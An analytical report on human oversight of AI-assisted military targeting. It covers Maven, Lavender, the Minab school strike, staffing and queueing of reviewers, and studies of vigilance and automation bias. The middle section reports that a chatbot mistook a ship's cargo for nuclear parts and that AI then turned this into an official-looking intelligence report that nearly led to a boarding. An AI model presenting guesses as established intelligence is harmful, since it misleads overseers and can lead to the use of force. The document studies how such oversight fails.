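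Abraham's sources say that officers were free to adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind it. This contradicts the directives, if they required an independent examination of every target. Either someone waived the requirement, officers ignored it, or Abraham's sources are wrong. Israel has not published the system's logs, which might settle the question by showing how long each file stayed open and whether the analyst opened the raw intelligence.

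The pace of the bombing also does not establish whether lawyers reviewed targets diligently. The Israeli Air Force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time, and finds it implausible that they could review so many targets diligently. But his figures leave each lawyer almost 17 minutes per target, which may be enough to read a well-prepared file, though not to put one together. The air force also did not say in its announcement how many targets analysts had prepared before the war or how many came from Lavender.

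Elliott and Cox disagree about whether to separate the intelligence staff who develop targets from the operations staff who choose weapons. Elliott wants them separated so that the people carrying out the killing do not also decide whom to kill. He worries about another Israeli tool, Fire Factory, which Mimran and Dahan describe as merging the two steps. Cox replies that the two staffs work together for good reason, and that separating them would put civilians at greater risk. The success of either arrangement may depend on requiring someone who did not propose the target to look at the original intelligence.

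### Maven in the war with Iran

US officials have said more in public about Maven than Israel has about Lavender. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven had combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that people kept the final decision about what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

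It is less clear how far the software chose the targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two descriptions might refer to the same process. A point of interest becomes a target when an officer accepts it, and neither account says how much work the officer did before accepting it.

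The number of strikes in a day does not show how long each target was reviewed, because many people can review targets at once and can check buildings weeks ahead. The War on the Rocks article divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This would be the review time only if one person had made every decision in turn, starting when the war did. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg, as relayed in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, give a better guide. They said that in earlier conflicts staff could spend hours preparing proposed target lists and checking whether each target suited the operation's aims, and that Maven helped compress much of that work into minutes before the attack on Iran. They did not say how many minutes each target got.

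There is also no published count of the people who checked the targets. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* says, without giving a source, that target identification took 2,000 analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and that AI apparently reduced this to about 20 people in Iran. The comparison appears to come from a 2024 study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could roughly match the performance of the 2003 operation, which had employed more than 2,000. Her study long predates the war with Iran and drew largely on the corps' exercises, so it cannot show how many people worked on targets in 2026. A smaller team that processes as many targets may also make more mistakes.

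Tech Brew also cites US military tests, as of 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts about 84%. These figures are relevant to a nomination like the invented lorry, where the software has to recognise an object in a picture, but much less relevant to a building that the system labels from an old database entry.

Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that the command brought back only a handful of positions during the war. These specialists map where civilians are and propose less dangerous ways to attack, so they would normally help answer the last two questions in the table.

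### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US target database still listed it as a military site.

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, though it had been nearly complete for months. Its publicly known findings come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime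 of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That conclusion does not by itself establish whether software contributed to the attack.

The outdated label went uncorrected for years, although staff reviewed the building several times. Satellite images reviewed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* describes images from 2018 that showed bright paint and a football field. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation reported by The Decoder, a US analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry.

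Targeting officials reportedly used imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to explain, because commercial images already showed the football field in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The imagery may have been older than reported or too coarse, or nobody may have looked at it closely. These failures need different remedies, and only the full report is likely to show which occurred.

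Early accounts played down the role of AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed ordinary human mistakes in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its own sources. But Bloomberg later reported that, according to officials involved in the investigation, some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

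These accounts can all be true. People left a wrong label in a database, and nothing published shows that software independently chose the school. If Bloomberg's sources are right, AI contributed because staff trusted it to do a check that Palantir says the software was not meant to do. The software could therefore have worked as designed and still made the strike more likely. The public evidence goes no further than this, and it rests on leaks from an unpublished inquiry.

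In July, CNN cited three sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If staff already had these warnings, it is unclear why they would wait for Maven to flag old intelligence. Perhaps different people used different programs, but the published accounts do not cover this.

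What the military should fix depends on whether staff had any warning. Zee News reports that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these have already found some anomalies. The new functions should help if staff had no warning. If staff had warnings and overrode them to save time, they may override the new ones too, unless the system holds a flagged target until a named person has looked into it.

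Target vetting, an optional step in US doctrine, checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target and might have caught the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. It remains unclear whether anyone ordered it in this case. According to officials cited by Zee News, no member of the civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Reviewers who had only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military, as Semafor points out, so examining the same file more closely would not have helped them.

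The evidence they needed was public. Air Force Times notes that the school had its own website and was active on social media. If comparing a listed building with a recent satellite image and a public map takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Some buildings would need much longer, and a government can disguise a military site as a civilian one, but the ten-minute check only has to identify the targets that need a longer review. A football field beside a supposed naval facility would have been enough to justify one.

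Haste may explain why nobody caught the mistake in the last days before the war, but not why it went uncaught in the years before that. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards" in The Intercept (2026). Both accounts suggest a problem with routine upkeep of the database, which has to happen before an approver sees a nomination.

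### The AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship

During the same war, US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the command involved responded to their questions. Three senators later asked for inspectors general to investigate both this case and Minab, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. The planned operation was a boarding rather than an attack on a nominated target, but officers still had to decide whether to trust a document before they used force.

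An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a ship's manifest into a chatbot, along with classified intercepts and open-source information, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The chatbot mistook the cargo for parts of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to write this up as an intelligence report, which one source called "entirely false", and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and found the error.

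The second use of AI made the mistake harder to see. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains that the analyst put the finding into the standard format of an official report, which military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. A guess about the cargo that would have been recognisable as a chatbot's answer on a screen now looked like something an analyst had established.

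The officials who stopped the operation examined the intelligence behind the report. Rereading the report, however carefully, might only have confirmed that it was clear and in the right format. They could also get that intelligence in time, whereas at Minab the analyst's note about the site was in a system that the target database could not access. The disputed claim was also narrow, and an official can check a statement about a ship's cargo against its manifest much faster than anyone can work out whether a man belongs to an armed group.

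It also mattered that the operation could still be called off. Aircraft can turn round and a boarding party can stand down, so even a check made shortly before the operation was useful. The people who found the error had the authority to stop the operation, or could quickly reach someone who did.

The high stakes probably helped too. Boarding a Chinese ship could have led to a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state, so everyone involved had a reason to ask where the information came from. A single building on a list of 1,000 targets does not get that attention, even if it is a school.

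This case does not show that the US military had a reliable procedure for catching such errors. The published accounts do not say who ordered the closer look or why. The error reached the people preparing the operation, and TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through first. One source told CNN that similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, so this case cannot show how often officials find them in time.

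An armed force could still make the part of this check that worked routine. Each nomination could show which statements came from software, when someone last verified them, and how to open the original material. Someone who did not write the nomination would then have to open that material before approving the strike target. For the irrigation lorry, the approver would have seen that recognition software had produced the words "rocket launcher" from a single image, and that no person had checked them. The approver might still have accepted the nomination, but the 91% confidence score would have been less persuasive.

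## Setting how many reports one person handles

The time a reviewer can give to one report depends on how many others are waiting. A planner can estimate the minimum staff from three numbers:

Reviewers needed = reports a day × minutes per report ÷ productive minutes in a shift

In June 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 200,218 confirmed strikes in DELTA, or about 6,674 a day. The table is based on six productive hours per reviewer per shift, after breaks, handovers and meetings. Both this figure and the times per report are assumptions. One Israeli officer said he spent twenty seconds on each nomination, while five minutes might be enough to watch two short videos, pause them and search for duplicates.

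| Assumed time per report | Reports per person per shift | Reviewers needed each day | With two reviews of every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,080 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 minutes | 180 | 37 | 74 |
| 5 minutes | 72 | 93 | 185 |
| 10 minutes | 36 | 185 | 371 |

These figures are minimums. They cover only the people at work on a given day, so if everyone works five days in seven, 93 reviewers a day means about 130 on the payroll, before allowing for leave and sickness. The ministry's total also excludes claims that analysts checked and rejected. If they rejected one claim in five (an invented rate), they would have 8,342 to check each day, which would take 116 people at five minutes per claim.

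Planners should use the mean time per report, which can be much longer than the typical time. Suppose four reports in five take two minutes, and the fifth takes 15 because someone has to find an older image. The mean is then 4.6 minutes. An office that planned for the typical two minutes would have 37 reviewers when it needed 85.

The best way to find the mean is to time reviewers over whole shifts, on a realistic mix of reports, while they make every check the job requires. Short trials can mislead. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) describes an example from cytology, where screeners look through a microscope for abnormal cells in cervical samples. US regulators allowed up to 200 slides a day with software assistance, based on a trial that reported daily rates as high as 320. The trial's organisers had calculated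 that figure by multiplying one person's fastest hour by eight, and nobody in the trial had screened 320 slides in a day.

### Why average capacity is not enough

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each report can clear 12 an hour, and an office of 93 reviewers would receive almost exactly 12 an hour per person. They can keep up if the reports are already there when the shift starts, but not if reports arrive at random. Each reviewer will then sometimes have nothing to do and at other times have several reports waiting, and cannot use the idle minutes to check reports that have not arrived yet.

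The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes reports in order. Reports arrive independently of one another, and the time each check takes varies randomly, with many short checks and a few long ones. In the long run, the mean time from a report's arrival to the end of its check, in hours, is:

1 ÷ (reports the reviewer can clear per hour − reports that arrive per hour)

With nine arrivals an hour, the delay is 1 ÷ (12 − 9) hours, or 20 minutes. With 11 it is an hour, and with 11.5 it is two hours. With 12 the queue never settles at a stable length. Going from nine to 11 arrivals an hour adds 22% more reports but triples the delay. Even at 11, the reviewer is idle for about 8% of the time, which a manager could mistake for spare capacity.

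Sharing a queue shortens delays a great deal. If ten reviewers draw from one list instead of separate ones, the same model gives a mean of 5.6 minutes when 90 reports arrive an hour, and 9.3 minutes when 110 do. Each person does as much work as before, but a report no longer waits behind a slow case while another reviewer is free. Sharing adds no capacity, so the list still grows without limit if 120 reports arrive an hour. Real delays would probably be longer, because an assault can produce many strikes at once, while arrivals in the model are independent.

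An hour's delay may not matter for a strike report, unless a commander needs the report to decide whether to attack again. An hour is usually far too long for a nomination of a moving target.

### How a backlog shortens each look

Suppose a reviewer who spends five minutes on each report can check 72 a day, but 90 arrive. The backlog grows by 18 a day and reaches 90 after five days. Another 90 arrive on the sixth day. If a manager wants all 180 cleared by the end of that shift, the reviewer has two minutes for each report and will have to drop some of the checks.

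The cytology study shows which checks people drop. The software picks out 22 spots on each slide, and a screener who sees anything abnormal in them is supposed to examine the whole slide. Elsheikh and colleagues followed three screeners for eight weeks, asking them first to work as usual, then to go as fast as they felt was safe, and finally to aim for about 15% more than that. Between the first and last phases, average output rose from 87.8 slides a day to 118.5, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides marked abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3% (or 8.6%, going by the paper's counts for each screener). The rate of missed abnormal slides rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, but there were only 11 misses in the first phase and 21 in the last, so the rise could be due to chance.

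In interviews afterwards, the screeners said they had stopped looking outside the 22 spots. They had treated subtle warning signs as normal and stopped showing difficult slides to colleagues. Managers had told them there was no quota, but the screeners set themselves one, and two worked to a timer.

This was a small study with no comparison group, and the slides in the last phase may have contained fewer abnormalities. Even so, the interviews are a useful warning for strike review. Under pressure, the screeners kept looking at what the software had selected and gave up the part of the search they controlled. A hurried strike reviewer who did the same would still watch the clip but stop looking for independent evidence.

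Studies in radiology also link speed to errors, though less consistently. *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* compared 190 errors in which a radiologist failed to see something with 64 in which the radiologist saw it but misjudged it. Radiologists were working at 6.0 cases an hour when they made the first kind of error and 5.0 when they made the second. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study in which CT scans with errors took 25.8 minutes to report and scans without errors took 25.0, a difference that chance could explain. That study covered only 27 CT exams and did not test the effect of ordering radiologists to work faster.

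Researchers can also overstate the effect of volume. AuntMinnie reports that radiologists read an average of 46.6 exams on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. But reading more exams gives a radiologist more chances to make at least one mistake, so this gap would appear even if the error rate per exam never changed. An office that studies its own reviewers should compare errors per report, not the number of shifts with an error.

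### Shift length, breaks and night work

Giving reviewers more time per report may not be enough if they have been working too long. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, studied 5,191 bowel scans read by seven radiologists at two British hospitals. Doctors later confirmed a polyp or cancer in 12.3% of the scans that a radiologist read first that day, but in 7.6% of those read fifth or later. At one hospital the time spent on normal scans did not fall during the day, so haste cannot be the whole explanation. The radiologists may have read some urgent cases first, which would exaggerate the decline, although both hospitals normally worked in date order.

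Obaro and colleagues suggest at least 20 minutes per bowel scan and no more than four scans without a break. Their example is a four-hour session with two blocks of four scans and half an hour's rest between them, which allows at most 105 minutes of reading at a stretch. A strike report takes less time than a scan, so an office adapting this rule should use the 105-minute limit rather than the four-scan limit.

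Other results depend on the task. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* covers an analysis of five sets of data, in two of which radiologists became less likely to detect abnormalities as the session went on. The largest effect was in a set of 100 chest CT scans read under a time limit, and it did not appear in shorter sets of 27 to 50 mammograms. (The next section covers vigilance decrement, the fall in detection during a monotonous watch.)

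The American Society of Cytopathology has turned such evidence into working rules, printed in the pathology magazine CAP Today. Staff should screen cervical slides for no more than seven hours in 24, and an eight-hour day must include two paid 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch, all free of data entry and other duties. Six productive hours is therefore a slightly cautious assumption for strike reviewers, but nobody has tested it on them. Interruptions could reduce the real figure. According to *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, some studies found that colleagues or calls interrupted radiologists every four to 12 minutes. At that rate, many five-minute checks would be interrupted.

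The evidence on night work is weaker. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* cites studies that found more errors at night, especially after midnight. But *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts in a set of 1,006 X-rays, though radiologists had missed only 67 findings, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

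Covering nights also leaves fewer reviewers on each shift. Dividing 93 reviewers evenly over three eight-hour shifts puts 31 on each. If they work six of the eight hours and stagger their breaks, about 23 are checking reports at any moment.

### How many drones one person can supervise

A supervisor on the loop has a different problem, because several drones may need attention while all of them keep flying. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles one person can effectively control:

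Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to correct the problem. Dividing neglect time by interaction time and adding one estimates how many vehicles one operator can handle. If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the formula gives 9 ÷ 1 + 1, or ten drones. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier simulated search task in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites a range of eight to twelve.

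The formula assumes that only one drone needs the operator at a time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning manual tasks, estimates that ten robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that these averages do not limit how many robots might request help at once or how long they would wait.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula:

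Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits two minutes for attention, the number one person can handle falls from ten to four. To see how long drones really wait, the researchers had 12 people each supervise four simulated attack drones for two half-hour sessions. In the busier session, waiting reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. In that session, 72% of the waiting time arose because participants had not noticed that a drone needed attention, and less came from queues behind other drones.

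In one group, software armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the supervisor vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The group's predicted capacity still fell by 36%. Each group had only three people, so the percentages are rough, but the result is a reason to doubt that more automation lets a supervisor safely take on proportionally more drones.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. If the same limit applied to five-minute strike reports, a reviewer should get about 50 a shift instead of 72, and Ukraine's June volume would need 132 reviewers a day instead of 93. These figures are a guess because the limit comes from a different task, though the queueing model also implies that reviewers need some slack.

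*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes a more recent field exercise that appears to exceed these limits. Two trained commanders took turns running swarms that often had more than 100 real and simulated vehicles. Their estimated workload reached the overload threshold in 377 of 12,181 readings, or about 3%. But Oregon State University quotes Adams, one of the researchers, as saying that the commanders did not steer each vehicle. They chose a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, much as a quarterback does in American football.

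The exercise measured how hard the commanders were working but did not test whether they would have noticed one vehicle heading for the wrong target. It also had no direct measure of visual workload, so the researchers used average values from a model. Visual workload is the most important part for someone who has to watch video. Choosing plays also does not reduce the work of judging targets. If one command launches ten drones at ten different targets, the supervisor still has ten judgements to make.

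As an earlier section showed, a drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If two drones reach that distance together and a supervisor needs ten seconds to judge each target, only eight seconds remain for the second after the first is judged. An armed force should therefore limit how many drones can reach the point of decision at once, as well as how many one person supervises in total.

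### More staff, caps, sorting and sampling

Suppose an office receives 6,674 reports a day and has 20 reviewers. At five minutes per report, they can check 1,440 a day, or 22%. Suppose also that 2% of all reports, about 133, are wrong. The office has four main options.

| Remedy | What the office does | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | Brings in 73 more reviewers and checks everything | Whatever the available evidence cannot show |
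| A cap, with the right to stop the flow | Checks 1,440 and holds the other 5,234 | Nothing that goes through, but the held reports wait |
| Sorting by risk | Checks the 1,440 that look most doubtful | 5,234 that look safe, including confident mistakes |
| Random sampling | Checks 1,440 chosen by chance | 5,234, with about 104 of the 133 errors |

Hiring more staff is the simplest way to reduce the number of reports each person handles, if the office can find and train them, but it does not improve reports that merely repeat the software's label.

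A cap on the number of reports protects the time a reviewer has for each one. Cytology has long used caps. The US federal rule, which Roberson (2012) quotes, allows a screener no more than 100 slides in 24 hours and forbids laboratories from using that number as a performance target. Supervisors must also set a limit for each screener based on accuracy and reassess it at least every six months. New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) gives the state's current limit as 80 cervical slides for eight hours of work. Only hours spent examining slides count, so a screener who does this for four hours may examine 40. Slides examined for a second employer count towards the same limit.

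A strike-review office should not copy its caps from pathology. PathologyOutlines, an online reference for pathologists, lists daily limits of 100 slides in the United States, 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in the United Kingdom. These limits differ threefold for the same task, so a cap must depend partly on how many misses a regulator will tolerate and how much it will pay to avoid them.

A cap also needs a rule for what happens when reviewers reach it. If the supervisor is on the loop, limiting the number of reviews would let more attacks go ahead unreviewed. In that case, the cap has to apply to launches, and the supervisor needs the authority to stop them.

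Stopping the flow of reports lets real threats through. The Cipher Brief argues that during a mass drone attack, requiring a person to approve each interception could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire. It would keep individual approval for slower, higher-stakes decisions. The argument is strongest for shooting down incoming drones and much weaker for attacks on vehicles or buildings with people inside.

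As well as setting a maximum, the cytology society requires a full manual examination of at least 15% of slides, or twice the share that turn out abnormal if that is higher. A strike-review office could likewise require reviewers to open independent evidence for a fixed share of reports, so they could not drop that check to meet a busy day's target.

Sorting by risk uses scarce time well if the sorting is good. If the most doubtful 1,440 reports contained 70% of the errors, reviewers would have a chance to catch 93 errors, compared with 29 in a random sample of the same size. But an office that sorts by the software's confidence scores will pass over errors in reports with high scores. The report on the irrigation lorry, which scored 91%, might never have reached a reviewer. Better reasons to send a report for review are that only one sensor detected the target, that nobody has recently verified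 a building's use, or that another claim has nearly the same time and coordinates.

Sorting also changes what reviewers see. *Radiologist burnout* points out that reading many normal scans helps radiologists remember what normal anatomy looks like, a benefit they would lose if AI took those scans away. Strike reviewers who see only suspicious reports could similarly forget what an ordinary one looks like.

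Random sampling gives every error the same chance of review, however confident the software was. It is acceptable as the only check on records but hard to defend as the only check on nominations, because the force would attack every target outside the sample without anyone having looked at it.

For strike reports, sorting and sampling work better together. New York State Department of Health (2016) proposed combining them in cytology by having laboratories re-examine at least 10% of the slides that screeners had called negative, including some chosen at random and some from patients at higher risk. Re-examined slides would count towards the checker's own daily limit, so a laboratory could not add second reviews to an already full day's work.

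The 20 reviewers could spend 1,240 checks on the most doubtful reports and 200 on a random sample of the rest. If the rest contained 43 errors, the sample would include only one or two a day, and the office would need several weeks of samples to learn how many errors its sorting was missing.

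## Finding the few wrong reports among many correct ones

Even an office with enough staff and time will miss some errors, because wrong reports are rare and look much like correct ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 strike reports are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 70% of the wrong reports but mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer flags 63 reports, of which 14 are wrong and 49 are correct, and misses the other six wrong reports.

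Someone who approved all 1,000 reports without looking would be right 98% of the time. The careful reviewer is right on 945 reports, or 94.5%. If managers ranked staff by their share of right decisions, the careful reviewer would rank lower.

### Why a reviewer can miss more errors and still look better

Psychologists analyse this kind of work with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to raise an alarm. Suppose each report leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong reports arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, since some correct reports look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer flags a report when their suspicion passes a threshold, which the theory calls the criterion. The distance between the two groups is called sensitivity, or d′. If suspicion follows a bell curve of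 the same width in both groups, then:

d′ = z(share of wrong reports flagged) − z(share of correct reports flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the careful reviewer, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.05) is −1.65, so d′ is 2.17.

Now suppose this reviewer gets tired of hearing that most of their flags were mistaken, and starts demanding stronger evidence before flagging a report. Their d′ is still 2.17, but they now catch only 30% of the errors. According to the formula, they also flag only 0.35% of the correct reports, or about three.

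| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct reports flagged | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 14 | 6 | 49 | 94.5% |
| Equally able, but reluctant to flag | 6 | 14 | 3 | 98.3% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |

The reluctant reviewer has the best score in the table but misses more than twice as many errors as before, even though their eyesight and training haven't changed. More rest or sharper images might help a reviewer whose sensitivity has fallen, but a reviewer whose threshold for flagging a report has risen needs to change their beliefs about how common errors are, or about what the office will blame them for.

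### Long watches

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying missed detections in 1943, after the air force's radar operators failed to notice German submarines. In his best-known laboratory test, volunteers watched a pointer step round a clock face and reported the occasional double step. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that the test lasted more than two hours and that even highly motivated people made mistakes.

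In Mackworth's experiments, detection fell after the first half hour, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay closer attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced it. Shift supervisors can therefore help tired reviewers more by scheduling breaks or giving feedback than by telling them to concentrate.

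How much and how quickly detection declines depends on the task. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of monotonous work. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* describes research on trained lifeguards whose detection of drowning swimmers fell significantly within ten minutes, whatever their experience.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. In the 1960s, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less able to see one. Klein and Feltmate also discuss the simpler possibility that people stop looking for a while. Someone who is daydreaming reports neither real signals nor false ones, which is hard to distinguish statistically from a higher threshold for reporting combined with lower sensitivity.

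These findings apply more directly to a supervisor watching drones than to someone reading finished reports. Targets in vigilance experiments appear only briefly, so an observer who looks away misses them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work the image stays on the screen until the person moves on. A reviewer whose mind wanders during a twelve-second clip can replay it if they notice the lapse. The drone supervisor can't do this and is also rarely needed. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how people who supervise very reliable automation become passive and may struggle to understand what went wrong when it fails.

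In one experiment on a military task, reported in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants looked for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection when participants were alert, but it seemed to protect against the effects of tiredness, since detection with its help did not get worse as they tired. Tired participants did become more confident in their false alarms, so a shift leader should be wary of treating a reviewer's certainty at the end of a night as evidence.

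### Errors that hardly ever appear

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even when they can look for as long as they like. The best-known experiment, published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, used an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Out of 20 wrong reports, a reviewer would miss one or two at the lower rate and six at the higher rate.

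This is the prevalence effect, and it has held up well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) assembles 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It describes earlier work in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% purely because targets became rarer, and in which radiologists and airport security officers behaved much like novices. The conditions also resemble those of strike review, in that the image stays in view and the searcher decides when to stop. Butusov estimated that 99% of the data in Ukraine's scheme was accurate, which would make errors as rare as Wolfe's rarest targets.

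Miss rates in real jobs can be higher still. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites rates of up to 30% in radiology and 95% in baggage screening. Real bags and scans are also hard to read, so these figures do not measure the effect of rarity alone.

Most of the evidence points to a change in threshold, as with the reluctant reviewer in the table. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account in which searchers have one threshold for how much evidence they need to call something a target, and another for how long they search before giving up. They demand more evidence when targets are rare. A strike reviewer can make the same mistake, seeing something odd on a lorry's bed and deciding it is probably nothing because it nearly always is.

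Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, tracked when participants' minds wandered, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, breaks and varied work may help strike reviewers more than instructions to be suspicious. But this is one experiment against a large literature, and both explanations may be partly true.

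Strike reviewers are less certain to show the full effect, because much of it depends on feedback. When an experimenter tells searchers after every image whether they were right, they keep hearing that nothing was there and learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which the effect appeared only with feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even began to see the rare category too often.

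Strike reviewers rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong, which might protect them from drifting towards approval. But the feedback they do get is probably lopsided. A unit that loses points or a target because a reviewer wrongly flagged its report will complain, whereas a wrong report that a reviewer accepts usually produces no complaint. In the 1,000-report example, the careful reviewer could hear of 49 false alarms and none of the six misses, which would probably push them towards approving more reports.

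The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. Only one improved detection. The researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and participants got feedback, then returned to rare targets without feedback. People kept the lower threshold for a while, but they also raised more false alarms. (Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which forced delays did help, so slowing people down may work for some tasks.)

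A strike-review office could copy the bursts by starting each session with a few old reports, half of them wrong, and giving reviewers the answers immediately. Nobody has tested this on strike reviewers. The method would also produce more flags, and the office would need staff to resolve them. A later section covers seeded tests, a related method that places known errors among live reports.

### Agreeing with the machine

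Unlike searchers in baggage experiments, who usually start with only an image, strike reviewers also start with the automated report's answer, and that answer changes what people report seeing.

The clearest demonstration with professionals comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They believed that an AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

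These were trained radiologists, and the images contained the evidence they needed. Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion still did much worse than beginners given a correct one.

#### Holbrook and colleagues' simulated decisions to kill

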